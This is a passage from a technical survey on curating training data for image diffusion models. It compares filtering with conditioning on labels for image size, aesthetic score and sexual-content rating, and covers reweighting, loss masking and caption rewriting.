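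where $L_1$ is the average error on good images when the network receives $g=1$, and $L_0$ is the average error on the others when it receives $g=0$. A developer who filters minimises $L_1$ alone. If the network is flexible enough to behave in one way when it receives 1 and in an unrelated way when it receives 0, training can minimise both parts at once. When a user asks for $g=1$, that network generates exactly what the filtered model would generate.

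This shows only that conditioning can match filtering. Conditioning can do better because a real network uses mostly the same weights for both values of $g$. A small, soft photograph of a heron still shows how a heron's neck joins its body, and the network can use that knowledge when it draws a sharp heron. But the shared weights can also carry over the softness. Conditioning therefore works well if the network learns to connect the softness with the label and the heron with the word "heron", and we need experiments to find out how well a network does this.

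The tie also rests on assumptions that hold better for some labels than for others.

The labels have to be accurate. An image's recorded size can mislead, because someone may have enlarged an old thumbnail before posting it. A size filter would let that file through too, so this error hurts both filtering and conditioning. The opposite error hurts only filtering, which discards a small but crisp image that a conditioned network would still learn from under a low size. This difference matters a great deal when a classifier supplies the labels and marks many harmless images as bad.

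The developer also needs enough computing power to train on the extra images. SDXL's first training stage ran for 600,000 steps with 2,048 images in each, or about 1.2 billion images with repeats. If the program drew images evenly from the dataset, as the published procedure does, about 480 million of those were images that a 256-pixel minimum would have excluded. A filtered run of the same length would have used each larger image about 1.6 times as often. Conditioning is worth this computation only if the network learns more from the small images than it would from further repeats of the large ones.

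Another assumption is that the data include large images of whatever is requested. If every photograph of some extinct bird in the collection is 150 pixels wide, the network has never been trained on the bird's name with a large size, so it has to extrapolate to produce a sharp picture. It might do this well, since its training included other birds at both sizes. Filtering would have removed every picture of the bird, so conditioning has the advantage here too, but the tie between the two practices no longer applies.

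Finally, the person generating the picture sets the label. This is harmless for size, because a blurry picture requested on purpose endangers nobody. The argument shows that a conditioned model can produce what a filtered model produces when the user asks for "good", but it doesn't cover what the model produces when the user asks for "bad". A developer who wants the model to be unable to produce certain images at all, as Emad Mostaque did with sexual images, needs a different argument.

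### Size labels that change the subject

In SDXL's design, asking for a larger picture can also change what the picture shows. Berrada, Astolfi and colleagues (*On Improved Conditioning Mechanisms and Pre-training Strategies for Diffusion Models*, 2024) found this when they retrained five published designs from scratch at Meta, on ImageNet and on a public set of 12 million captioned images. Like Podell and colleagues, they favor keeping imperfect images because strict filtering may deprive a model of much of the available data. But they say the size and crop labels interfere with the rest of the request because SDXL adds them to the noise-level vector.

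Their remedy uses the order in which a diffusion model works. The early denoising steps settle the composition and subject of a picture, and the later ones add detail. Berrada and colleagues therefore moved the class name out of the shared vector and into the network's attention layers, and split the labels into two kinds. Labels that affect the composition, such as crop position and aspect ratio, act throughout. Labels that affect only detail, such as resolution, have a weight that changes with the time $t$, which runs from 1 for pure noise to 0 for the finished picture:

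$$\gamma(t) = \frac{1 - \cos\big(\pi(1-t)^{\alpha}\big)}{2}.$$

The weight rises from 0 to 1, and a larger $\alpha$ delays the rise. With $\alpha = 1$, it reaches 0.5 midway through the process. With $\alpha = 8$, the value that worked best, it is still below 0.07 with a fifth of the process left, so the requested size has almost no influence until the picture's contents are fixed.

To measure the interference, they generated groups of ten pictures from the same prompt and starting noise, changing only the requested size. They then used LPIPS, a distance between images estimated by a neural network, to measure how different the pictures looked. The average distance was 0.33 with SDXL's constant weighting and 0.04 with $\alpha = 8$.

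The effect on FID was much smaller. In ImageNet models at 256 pixels, FID was 3.29 without labels, 3.08 with labels at constant weight, and 3.04 with the delayed weight. Labelling improved FID by about 6 per cent, close to the 8 per cent in the test by Podell and colleagues. These figures hold only if the requested sizes follow the same mix as the training images. When Berrada and colleagues requested 512 by 512 for every image, FID rose to 4.48 with constant weight and 4.12 with the delayed weight, both worse than the model without labels.

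That last result doesn't show whether requesting one large size every time, as a user normally would, makes the pictures better or worse. FID compares the generated pictures with the whole training set, which contains images of many sizes, so a model scores worse if it produces only the kind of picture that goes with a large original, even though that is what the user wants. The fixed request improved FID in the earlier test by Podell and colleagues, perhaps because most ImageNet pictures need enlarging to reach 512 pixels, which makes blur a much greater problem than at 256. Human ratings of pictures at different requested sizes would answer this question better than either test.

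Some of the change in subject may also reflect the data accurately. If large photographs on the web more often show landscapes and small ones more often show products, a network that has learned the data well should draw more landscapes when asked for a large size. A filter on size would shift the subjects in the same direction, and users could not undo it. The delayed weight suppresses this link, so a user can ask for the detail of large photographs with the subjects of the whole collection. Filtering can't offer that combination, which gives conditioning an advantage where the general argument found a tie.

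Berrada and colleagues extended the method to random mirroring. Developers often mirror training pictures to get more variety, but a caption that mentions a teddy bear's right arm becomes wrong when the picture is mirrored. Telling the model which pictures were mirrored barely changed the scores, with FID falling from 8.43 to 8.40, though their sample pictures followed left and right more reliably.

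They also gave the labels a guidance strength of their own, separate from the push towards the prompt:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \lambda\big[\beta\,\epsilon_{c,s} + (1-\beta)\,\epsilon_{\varnothing,s}\big] + (1-\lambda)\,\epsilon_{\varnothing,\varnothing}.$$

Here $\epsilon_{c,s}$ is the noise estimate with labels $c$ and prompt $s$, and $\varnothing$ marks a missing input. $\lambda$ sets how strongly the estimate is pushed towards the prompt, and $\beta$ how strongly it is pushed towards the labels. At $\beta = 1$ the labels have their ordinary effect, and the best FID came at $\beta = 1.375$. This method requires a third noise estimate at every step.

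### What later open models did

Size labels did not become standard. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal et al., 2024), which shares several authors with the SDXL paper, describes Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 3. In that model, the vector that carried six label numbers in SDXL holds only the noise level and a summary of the prompt.

The change seems to have followed from a decision about speed. A training program normally runs each image through the autoencoder and each caption through the text encoders every time it uses them. Esser and colleagues ran these networks once over the whole dataset and stored the results. For a version with 2 billion parameters, running the largest text encoder during training would have made each step almost twice as long, and the autoencoder would have added another 14 per cent. But once the program has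 stored an encoded image, it can't crop that image differently each time, which Esser and colleagues call a disadvantage of the method. They cut a square from the middle of every image for the first stage and sorted images into buckets by shape for the later, larger ones, so there were no random crops for a crop label to describe.

They also went back to removing images by quality, discarding those with a low predicted rating before training. They discarded sexual images as well, along with near-duplicates, which a generator is more likely to copy. Stability AI had used micro-conditioning for one generation of its main model before it returned to filtering, and it did not publish a full-scale comparison of the two.

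Tencent's Hunyuan-DiT, an open generator for Chinese and English prompts, uses image size and style as inputs in versions up to 1.1 but not from version 1.2 on. Hugging Face's documentation page *HunyuanDiT2DModel* lists this change without giving a reason. *Hunyuan-DiT* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Tencent tagged its images for more than ten properties, including clarity, attractiveness, watermarks and sexual content, and then sorted them into tiers. Tencent used billions of image-text pairs in the lowest tier to train a CLIP model, a task where image quality matters less. The company trained the generator on a better set and used the best images, which people had helped to choose, for the final refinement.

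Hunyuan-DiT is a transformer network that cuts the latent into small patches and gives each patch a code for its position. To handle pictures of different shapes, Li and colleagues also rescaled these codes so that pictures of every size span the same range. They found that the network learned faster and handled new sizes better. Stable Diffusion 3 uses a related scheme.

FLUX, a family of open models from Black Forest Labs, a company founded by several of Stable Diffusion's creators, also does not use size labels. AMD's *Flux architecture deep dive* describes FLUX's conditioning vector as the sum of the noise level, a summary of the prompt and, optionally, the guidance strength. It also describes separate position codes for height and width. The FLUX code on Hugging Face has the same inputs and none for original size or crop position.

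Position codes can replace the target size, because they encode the shape of the image being generated, but they can't replace the original size. When the program enlarges a 200 by 300 pixel photograph to 256 by 384, the patches get the same position codes as those of a photograph that was 256 by 384 from the start. A developer who drops the original-size label must therefore remove the enlarged images or accept some blur.

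A transformer can also train on small images without enlarging them, because it accepts sequences of different lengths. *Native-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2025) presents a model that splits each image into as many patches as its resolution requires and packs images of different sizes into one batch. The developer can therefore keep small images without blurring or labelling them. The model learned from class names, not full captions.

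In the ratings that Li and colleagues collected from more than 50 evaluators, Stable Diffusion 3 produced acceptable pictures 56.7 per cent of the time and SDXL 42.7 per cent. A generator can do well without size labels, although Stable Diffusion 3 also had better captions, a better autoencoder and a different architecture. Its developers could be selective about quality if that left them enough good images, and the argument for size labels is strongest for developers who would have too few left.

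## Labels for quality and for sexual content

Image size and crop position can be measured, but someone has to judge whether an image is attractive or too sexual for a general audience. A different rater would produce different labels, and so would a classifier trained on that rater's labels. Conditioning can match filtering only if the labels are accurate, so matching it is harder when the labels are judgements than when they are measurements.

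### One score as a cut-off and as an input

Within eight months, Stability AI used aesthetic scores both to filter training images and to condition a model. According to its *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*, the developers trained Stable Diffusion 2.0 only on images that scored at least 4.5 with LAION's predictor and passed the strict punsafe filter. The images that passed counted equally in training, whatever their aesthetic score.

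SDXL came with a second model, the refiner, which takes an aesthetic score as input. Podell and colleagues trained it on high-quality, high-resolution images, and only on the 200 least noisy of the 1,000 noise levels. SDXL adds a little noise to the base model's latent, and the refiner removes it while following the same prompt. In the SDXL user study, people picked the refined pictures 48.4 per cent of the time and the unrefined pictures from the base model 36.9 per cent.

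Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion XL*, a documentation page for its diffusers software, lists two aesthetic scores that users can set for the refiner but not for the base model. The score for the prompt defaults to 6.0, and the score for the negative prompt defaults to 2.5. The refiner receives the aesthetic score, the original height and width, and the two crop coordinates as 256 sine and cosine values each, which together make a vector of 1,280. It has no input for the target size.

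Hugging Face cites the SDXL paper's section on micro-conditioning as the source of the aesthetic score, but that section describes only size and crop position. The next section adds only the target size, and the paper's sample code has no input for a score. The paper therefore leaves unclear which predictor rated the images, how many low-scoring images the refiner was trained on and how much the score contributes. Its user study doesn't answer the last question, because it compares pictures made with and without the whole refining stage.

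A quality label can also change little through the refiner, which normally runs only the last fifth of the denoising, after the base model has fixed the subject and composition. A higher score may change the texture of skin or leaves but would hardly change a pose. Users can set the refiner to do more of the denoising. Invoke's *Using the Refiner*, a help page for an image-generation program, explains that with a start setting of 0.8 the refiner runs the last 20 per cent of the process, and with a setting of 0 it runs all of it. The results at 0 would probably be poor, since Podell and colleagues specialised the refiner on low noise levels.

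### How a high and a low score steer a picture

The refiner's two scores work through classifier-free guidance. With a guidance scale $g$, the default scores and an empty negative prompt, each denoising step uses

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_k, \varnothing, 2.5) + g\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_k, c, 6) - \epsilon_\theta(z_k, \varnothing, 2.5)\big].$$

The network estimates the noise once with the prompt $c$ and a score of 6, and once with no prompt and a score of 2.5. The difference between these estimates combines the effects of the prompt and the score. Adding and subtracting $\epsilon_\theta(z_k, \varnothing, 6)$ separates them:

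$$\underbrace{\epsilon_\theta(z_k, c, 6) - \epsilon_\theta(z_k, \varnothing, 6)}_{\text{prompt}} \;+\; \underbrace{\epsilon_\theta(z_k, \varnothing, 6) - \epsilon_\theta(z_k, \varnothing, 2.5)}_{\text{score}}.$$

The guidance scale multiplies both the effect of the prompt and the effect of the score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that for one value in the latent the network estimates 0.50 with the prompt and a score of 6, 0.40 with no prompt and a score of 6, and 0.30 with no prompt and a score of 2.5. At the refiner's default scale of 7.5, the result is $0.30 + 7.5 \times 0.20 = 1.80$. If the user sets both scores to 6, it is $0.40 + 7.5 \times 0.10 = 1.15$. The network still receives the high score, but guidance no longer magnifies the contrast with a low one. When the scores differ, raising the scale to make the image follow the prompt more closely also strengthens the push towards high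 scores, unless the program computes a third estimate, as Berrada and colleagues did for size labels.

The score term has a simple meaning. A diffusion model's noise estimate points away from more probable latents, and the program subtracts it. By Bayes' rule, the score term therefore moves the latent in the direction in which the ratio

$$\frac{p(s=6 \mid z_k)}{p(s=2.5 \mid z_k)}$$

rises fastest. It steers towards pictures that would be much more likely to score 6 than 2.5. Any trait that is common among pictures with a 6 and rare among those with a 2.5 raises this ratio, whether or not it has anything to do with quality. A cut-off has the same bias in a weaker form. It makes such traits more common in the training data, but nothing multiplies the effect by 7.5 at every step.

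Steering away from a low score also requires low-scoring images in the training data. If the refiner was trained on few images scoring near 2.5, its estimate for that score is partly guesswork. A developer who discards every image scoring below 4.5 can't later give users a useful score of 2.5 to steer away from.

### Content ratings in illustration models

Models for anime and cartoon art are the closest test of labelling sexual images instead of discarding them. Their developers usually start from SDXL and train it further on pictures from community sites, where users tag each picture in detail. Danbooru, a source for many of these models, has over 8 million pictures. Such sites also record a content rating and a score from users, which means many sexual pictures already have human labels.

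NovelAI Diffusion V3, a well-known model of this kind, provides little evidence about these labels. *Improvements to SDXL in NovelAI Diffusion V3* (Ossa, Doğan and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of about 6 million tagged images, mostly illustrations, but doesn't mention quality or rating tags. Ossa and colleagues found that the model works well at guidance scales of 3.5 to 5, below the usual 7.5 for SDXL, and took this as a sign that their dataset has better labels. This is weak evidence because they also changed SDXL's noise schedule and training objective. The model is not open, and its developers used more selective data in the later stages of training.

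A better-documented example is Illustrious, an openly released model from the company Onoma AI. Park, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Illustrious*, arranged each picture's tags in a fixed order that they adopted from NovelAI: the number of people, the characters' names, the content rating, general tags, the artist, the quality and the year. They set the quality tag by the picture's place in a ranking by score:

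| Quality tag | Place in the ranking | Share of images |
|---|---|---|
| Worst quality | bottom 8 per cent | 8 per cent |
| Bad quality | 8 to 20 | 12 per cent |
| Average quality | 20 to 60 | 40 per cent |
| Good quality | 60 to 82 | 22 per cent |
| Best quality | 82 to 92 | 10 per cent |
| Masterpiece | top 8 per cent | 8 per cent |

Park and colleagues deliberately removed little. They dropped images smaller than 768 by 768 pixels and a few that were enormous or extremely elongated, but kept comics and low-quality pictures that other developers usually discard. They report that this lets the model draw rare things on request, such as crude pictures in the style of Microsoft Paint, without harming its overall quality. In later rounds of training they also filtered by aesthetic score and file compression, as well as using labels.

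The developers advise users who want harmless pictures to put the rating tag "general" in the prompt. They also released "guided" variants, made by weakening the trained model's ability to draw provocative pictures, which suggests that they didn't think the tag was enough for every use.

Pony Diffusion V6, another model built on SDXL, uses the tags rating_safe, rating_questionable and rating_explicit. Stable Diffusion Art's tutorial *Pony Diffusion XL v6 prompt tags* defines these as family-friendly, in between, and not safe for work. Users can put them in either the prompt or the negative prompt. According to the model's official page, *Pony Diffusion V6*, its developer trained it on about 2.6 million images, with roughly equal numbers of each rating. The developer also filtered out explicit content involving underage characters. This filter removes pictures that combine the two, whereas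 Emad Mostaque's argument concerned models that learn each from separate pictures.

None of these developers published a measure of how well the ratings separate a model's pictures. Park and colleagues measured only which pictures people preferred and how closely characters resembled the originals. To test the ratings, someone could run the same prompts and starting noise with each rating in turn, then have people or a classifier rate the pictures without seeing the request. For each requested rating, the test would record the share of pictures judged to have each rating. If the labels worked perfectly, every picture would be judged to have the rating requested. Ordinary users would care most about how often the model produces explicit pictures when the prompt says "general" and when it has no rating. Without these figures, the claim by Park and colleagues that their method "effectively prevented"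 inappropriate pictures rests on their own impressions and a few samples.

### When the label is wrong

In a set of 100,000 images of which 3 per cent are sexual, a classifier with the error rates that Schuhmann and colleagues gave for their earlier detector would flag about 2,890 of the 3,000 sexual images and about 7,720 of the 97,000 harmless ones. Nearly three-quarters of the flagged images would therefore be harmless.

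The 110 missed images stay in the training data under both filtering and conditioning. A conditioned model learns them under the label "safe", and they make up about 0.1 per cent of the images with that label.

Conditioning is meant to save the 7,720 harmless images, but it does so only in part. Suppose many of them show swimwear or bare shoulders. The conditioned model learns to draw these under the label "unsafe". If a user asks for a safe picture of a crowded beach, the model will tend to draw people in more clothes, as a filtered model would, because it has learned to associate swimwear mostly with the other label. If the user also puts "unsafe" in the negative prompt, guidance pushes the picture further from swimwear. The conditioned model still has the advantage of having trained on many more images of bodies, since it uses the same weights to draw clothed people.

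A finer label helps with this problem. A network given the punsafe score directly could learn that swimwear tends to score 0.4 and pornography 0.99, and a user could choose a value between them. Pony's "questionable" rating serves a similar purpose, with a single level between safe and explicit.

A correct label can become wrong when an image is cropped for training. Ossa and colleagues point out that a picture tagged "crown" often no longer contains a crown after it is cropped to a central square. Similarly, cropping an explicit picture down to the face leaves an ordinary portrait with an explicit rating. SDXL's crop label records where the image was cut, but not what was removed. Sorting images into buckets by shape avoids most of this. Ossa and colleagues did so, and their crops usually removed fewer than 32 pixels.

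### When the label carries other traits

Quality labels based on user votes can also reflect sexual content, because users of image sites vote on what a picture shows as well as how well it is drawn. *What is score_9 and how to use it in Pony Diffusion*, by the model's developer, reports that sexual pictures and certain popular characters get higher scores regardless of quality. Scores also differ between older and newer pictures, and a score of 100 may be exceptional on one site and average on another.

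Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has 1,000 harmless and 1,000 explicit pictures and tags those with over 100 votes "masterpiece". If 50 harmless and 200 explicit pictures qualify, four out of five tagged pictures are explicit. Adding "masterpiece" to an innocent prompt then also pushes the picture towards nudity, and guidance strengthens this effect. If the developer instead ranks the pictures within each rating and tags the top 8 per cent, 80 of each kind qualify, and the tag no longer indicates whether a picture is explicit. Park and colleagues noticed that scores varied over time and between ratings, and replaced fixed score ranges with percentiles in a moving window. They don't report whether this removed the link between the tags and sexual content.

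Pony Diffusion's developer relied less on votes, using them to choose a varied sample. The developer then personally rated about 20,000 pictures from 1 to 5, trained a small model on CLIP embeddings to imitate those ratings, and used it to score the whole collection. This replaces the crowd's preference for sexual pictures with one person's taste, and users still find a bias in the tags. The developer suggests sometimes leaving the tags out when applying an add-on that imitates a particular style.

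Artists' names cause a similar problem. *Towards Pony Diffusion V7*, by the model's developer, known online as AstraliteHeart, attributes a strong quality bias to them. AstraliteHeart removed the names from Pony Diffusion so that users couldn't simply copy an artist's style, which weakened the model's control over style. The proposed replacement was to group pictures by style with the help of human comparisons and give each group an invented tag such as "smooth_shading_48". Separate tags for style and quality would let users choose one without the other.

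Ordinary words used as labels can also bring in unwanted meanings. In Danbooru's tags, "doctor" can mean a profession or a character's name, and an early version of Illustrious had trouble with a prompt for a male doctor. The rating "general" also means an army officer in English. A made-up tag like rating_safe, or a separate numerical input like the refiner's, is less likely to cause this confusion.

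Quality tags can teach a model unintended associations, as happened with Pony Diffusion V6. Earlier versions gave the best pictures the tag score_9, slightly worse ones score_8, and so on. The developer, AstraliteHeart, wanted to let users request anything above a chosen level, so in V6 a picture in the top group received score_9, score_8_up, score_7_up and so on down to score_4_up. These tags always appeared together, so the network learned to associate good pictures with the whole string. AstraliteHeart compares this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. The developer noticed the problem only when training was more than half finished. Users now have to type the whole string, because score_9 alone has a much weaker effect.

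### When the label is missing

Some images come without a rating, and developers sometimes remove labels themselves. Illustrious's developers, like many others, randomly dropped tags during training so that the model wouldn't depend on long prompts. In about 4 per cent of cases, they kept no more than four tags. At first this could remove a tag that described provocative content, and the model then occasionally generated provocative images that nobody had asked for.

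If the training program sometimes drops the tag that marks provocative pictures, the network will sometimes generate such pictures when the prompt doesn't include the tag. Suppose 30 per cent of the pictures are provocative and the program drops their tag one time in ten. Out of 100 training examples, 3 are provocative pictures without the tag and 70 are harmless ones. About 4 per cent of the untagged examples are therefore provocative, and the network generates provocative pictures from untagged prompts about that often. Park and colleagues fixed this by never dropping these tags. A developer who labels sexual images with a classifier has the same problem with every image that the classifier misses.

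Park and colleagues also attached random strings of letters and digits to pictures with characteristics that the tags didn't cover, so that the network would associate those characteristics with the strings and not with ordinary words. They found that padding, the filler that brings every prompt to the same length, had unintentionally taken on this role. It had absorbed information about composition, which caused problems when guidance compared prompts of very different lengths.

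Users leave labels out as well. If $r$ is the rating and $y$ the rest of the prompt, a model that receives no rating generates from the mixture

$$p(x \mid y) = \sum_r p(r \mid y)\,p(x \mid y, r).$$

Pony Diffusion was trained on equal shares of the three ratings, so a prompt that gave no hint of the rating would produce explicit images about a third of the time and questionable ones another third. Prompts usually do give some hint. For example, "village background" probably appears more often with harmless pictures. Still, the default prompt on the model's official page lists all six score tags but no rating, so it does not steer ordinary users away from sexual content.

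The refiner avoids this problem for its aesthetic score. Its network requires a score at every step, so the software supplies defaults of 6.0 and 2.5 for users who do not set one. Word tags have no default unless the program adds them. Pony's own Discord bot adds the score tags automatically, but people who use other programs have to type or paste them in. A developer who wants a conditioned model to be safe for ordinary users should therefore make the software request a safe rating by default, although anyone who has the weights can change that default.

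Labels also don't make up for missing or uneven data. AstraliteHeart wrote that more than half of V6's training pictures were safe for work, which doesn't match the equal split between ratings on the official page unless some "questionable" pictures count as safe. The developer also found that the safe pictures weren't diverse enough and planned to add video game art, concept art and other material for the next version. The network can learn what rating_safe means and still have seen too few examples to draw a convincing safe picture of an unusual subject.

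AstraliteHeart also filtered before labelling, keeping only 2.6 million of about 10 million pictures for V6. The lowest score tag is score_4, so users can't put a tag for the worst pictures in the negative prompt. AstraliteHeart would have preferred to train on the full range of scores down to 1, but the extra pictures would have made training much more expensive.

### General-purpose models

SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX and Hunyuan-DiT have no documented input for an NSFW score. The closest equivalent is the SDXL refiner's aesthetic score input. Tencent and Stability AI instead used their labels for sexual content to sort or discard images.

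Conditioning on punsafe would take little engineering, since it is a single number and SDXL already accepts similar numbers as inputs. A developer would still have to decide whether an open model should learn sexual images at all.

The illustration models are the best available evidence on labelling sexual content, but they differ from a general-purpose model. Their developers started from SDXL, which was already trained on other data, and used drawings that people had rated. A developer who wanted to label billions of web photographs would have to rely on a classifier, which would wrongly flag many more pictures of people in swimwear as sexual than human raters would.

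## Practices between removing and labelling

A strict filter removes harmless pictures and can change who appears in the training data. Developers have limited such losses without adding a label as a separate input. They change how much each remaining image counts, use only part of the information in an image, rewrite captions, or change the order in which the network trains on the data.

### Reweighting the images that remain

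OpenAI noticed the skew when it compared versions of GLIDE trained on filtered and unfiltered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model generated more men than women, and the filtered model generated almost only men. OpenAI suspected that web images show women in sexual contexts more often than men, and that its classifiers might also be biased. It then counted keywords in the captions before and after filtering and found that "woman" had become 14 per cent less frequent and "man" 6 per cent less.

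To correct this, OpenAI gave each remaining image a weight, by which the training program multiplies that image's loss. A weight of 2 has the same effect as including the image twice. The weights come from another classifier, which receives equal numbers of images from the filtered and unfiltered datasets and learns to estimate which dataset an image came from:

$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid x)}{P(\text{filtered} \mid x)}.$$

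If the classifier puts the probability of "unfiltered" at 0.8, the weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

OpenAI explains the aim with a toy dataset that is half cats and half dogs. If there are 500 of each and a filter removes half of the cats and three-quarters of the dogs, 250 cats and 125 dogs remain. Dogs fall from 1/2 of the data to 1/3, so an ideal classifier gives a dog picture a probability of 0.6 of being "unfiltered", and its weight is 1.5. Cats rise from 1/2 to 2/3, which gives a cat picture a probability of about 0.43 and a weight of 0.75. With these weights, the 125 dogs and the 250 cats each count as 187.5 images. The correction for the words "woman" and "man" is much smaller. If they were equally common before filtering, a picture of a woman needs to count only about 9 per cent more than a picture of a man.

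The classifier must not be too accurate. If it learned exactly which images the filter removes, it would give every surviving image the same weight, because all of them are equally overrepresented. With 5 per cent of the data removed, that weight would be 0.95, which corrects nothing. OpenAI therefore used a very simple classifier on top of a small CLIP model, so that it would learn broad categories rather than the filter's precise boundary.

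After reweighting, one keyword was 1 per cent rarer than it had been originally and the other 1 per cent more common, so the gap between them shrank from 8 percentage points to 2. It isn't clear which is which, because OpenAI lists the words in a different order the second time. These figures describe the captions. For the generated pictures, the company says only that further training with the weights brought the filtered model much closer to the unfiltered one on the biased examples OpenAI had found.

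Reweighting suits cases where filtering has skewed representation, but it restores a group's share of the training data without restoring the variety of its images. If a filter removes pictures of women swimming, giving more weight to the remaining office portraits doesn't teach the model what a female swimmer looks like. If the filter removes every picture of a subject, there is nothing left to weight. Reweighting also targets the proportions of the unfiltered web, so it preserves existing imbalances, such as the larger number of male CEOs.

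The weights can counteract the filter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter removes 50,000 images from a million, including 9,000 of the 10,000 explicit ones, so that explicit images fall from 1 per cent of the data to about 0.1 per cent. A weighting classifier that recognises explicit images as a group will give each of the remaining 1,000 a weight of about 9.5, which restores their combined share to 1 per cent. CLIP embeddings separate sexual images well enough for LAION's detector to rely on them, so a weighting classifier built on CLIP could have this effect. A developer can cap the weights, but a low cap also weakens the correction for women.

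For its next model, OpenAI used looser broad filters for sexual and violent images, together with narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery (*DALL·E 3 System Card*, 2023). OpenAI says this enlarged the training data and reduced the bias against drawing women, though it gives no figures. People in images from an early version of DALL·E 3 tended to be white, young and female. OpenAI responded by having ChatGPT add more varied descriptions of people to vague prompts, a step that users of an open-weights model could skip.

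### Ignoring the damaged part of an image

A photograph with a watermark in one corner is still a good photograph everywhere else. ByteDance excluded such pictures from the training data of its generator Seedream 2.0, along with pictures that had subtitles, overlaid text or mosaic patterns, and these made up about 35 per cent of its collection. *Seedream 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the company got many of them back:

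1. People marked the defects in 15,000 images, which an active-learning program had selected.
2. ByteDance trained a detector on these images to draw boxes around defects.
3. It kept an image if the boxes covered less than 20 per cent of it.
4. During training, the program left the boxed areas out of the loss.

In the notation of the ordinary training loss, with $m$ equal to 0 inside the boxes and 1 elsewhere, the last step amounts to

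$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert m \odot \big(\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_k, k, \tau(y))\big) \rVert^2\,\right],$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two grids cell by cell. (Seedream predicts a closely related quantity instead of the noise.) Suppose a picture of 1024 by 1024 pixels, with a latent of 128 by 128, has a watermark 512 pixels wide and 128 high. The mask covers 1,024 of the 16,384 latent cells, or about 6 per cent, and the network learns from the rest as usual. It gets no reward for drawing the watermark, and has to learn what belongs in that corner from other pictures.

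ByteDance reports that masking enlarged the effective dataset by 21.7 per cent. If it measured this against the 65 per cent that the old filter kept, masking recovered about 14 of the lost 35 percentage points. The company also says the model remained stable, but that doesn't show how much the recovered images improved its pictures. Outsiders can't easily check, because ByteDance offers Seedream 3.0 as a service and has not released the weights. The method would work equally well for an open model.

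Masking suits defects that have clear edges and cover little of the picture. It can't help with blur or bad lighting, which affect the whole image, and the model still trains on any watermark the detector misses. Masking also works poorly for nudity, because a body often fills more than a fifth of the frame and, if the mask acts only on the loss, the network still receives the body as part of its noisy input.

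### Using poor images only under heavy noise

Adding enough noise to a blurry photograph and a sharp one makes them indistinguishable. *Ambient Diffusion Omni* (Daras, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains on good images at every noise level and on poor images only at high ones. The researchers train a classifier to tell good images from poor ones at each noise level. They use poor images from the level where the classifier's average output reaches 0.45, close to the 0.5 of a pure guess. For one mild blur, this level was 1.64.

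The idea rests on a bound that they prove. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the distributions of good and poor images, $D$ the greatest distance between any two images, and $\sigma$ the strength of the noise. Then

$$d(P_\sigma, Q_\sigma) \le d(P, Q)\cdot\frac{D}{2\sigma},$$

where $d$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Doubling the noise halves the bound. At high noise the poor images mislead the network only slightly, and there are many of them, so the extra data is worth the small error. At low noise the error outweighs the gain.

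Daras and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, after blurring 90 per cent of them. With the strongest blur, their method reached an FID of 6.16 (lower is better), compared with 8.79 for a model trained only on the clean tenth and 45.32 for one trained on all the images without distinguishing blurred from clean. The comparison didn't include a model given the amount of blur as a label, so it doesn't show whether labelling would have done as well.

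They also trained a small text-to-image model on four public datasets with about 38 million images. One of these, DiffusionDB, contains 10.7 million pictures from an outdated generator. When they used these pictures only at high noise, FID on a standard set of captioned photographs fell from 12.37 to 10.61.

The method works well for faults in fine detail, such as blur and compression marks. Colour shifts, fog and missing areas stay visible under much more noise, so the network can use images with these faults for only a small part of its training. If noise never hides a fault, the method excludes the image entirely, as a filter would. The method also works poorly for sexual images, because it would use them at high noise levels, where a diffusion model determines what a picture shows.

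### Describing the trait in the caption

Suppose one in five beach photographs carries a seller's watermark and no caption mentions it. A model that has learned these pictures well will add something like a watermark to about one in five of the beaches it draws. The user can't prevent this with a prompt, because the network hasn't connected watermarks with any word. If captions include "with a watermark in the corner" whenever there is one, a prompt that doesn't mention a watermark should produce a clean beach. Guidance strengthens the effect, because the empty-prompt estimate still includes some watermarks. An accurate caption is a label in ordinary words, and the network needs no new input for it.

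Web captions rarely describe an image fully. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, Betker, Goh and colleagues note that these captions leave out details such as the sink in a kitchen, the number and colours of objects, and any visible text, and that many are advertisements. For OpenAI's DALL·E 3, they trained a captioner, a language model that receives a CLIP embedding of the picture. They then trained it further on a small set of long, detailed descriptions and used it to write new captions for the whole dataset.

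Researchers measured the effect of rewriting captions by training identical image models on about a billion examples each, one with the original captions and the others with 95 per cent new ones. They scored the results by how close CLIP places each picture to its caption. The models with new captions scored slightly better on the original captions and much better on detailed ones, though the comparison on detailed captions somewhat favours them because the same captioner wrote the test prompts. *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (2023) reports more direct evidence from human judges. Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on rewritten captions raised the share of pictures that people judged successful from 29.25 to 48.06 per cent and improved FID from 17.87 to 14.84. A mixture of short and long captions worked best.

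An image model learns the patterns in its captioner's writing. If the captioner ends every caption with a full stop, a prompt without one may give worse results. Betker and colleagues kept 5 per cent of the original captions partly for this reason. Their model also works best with long prompts, so OpenAI uses GPT-4 to expand short ones. People who run an open model trained in this way must either use their own language model to expand prompts or write long ones themselves.

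Captioners also make mistakes. *Precision or Recall?* (2024) finds that both the accuracy and the completeness of captions affect how well a model follows prompts, but that accuracy matters more. A captioner may not recognise a rare plant or a cartoon character that the web page named correctly, so Alibaba's open model Qwen-Image learned from web captions, generated captions and combinations of the two (*Qwen-Image Technical Report*, 2025). Cropping can also make a caption wrong, as it did with the crowns in anime pictures. However, *i1* (2026), which presents a fully open generator, finds that models performed about equally well whether their captions were written from whole or cropped images. Writing several captions for each image helped, especially when there were few images.

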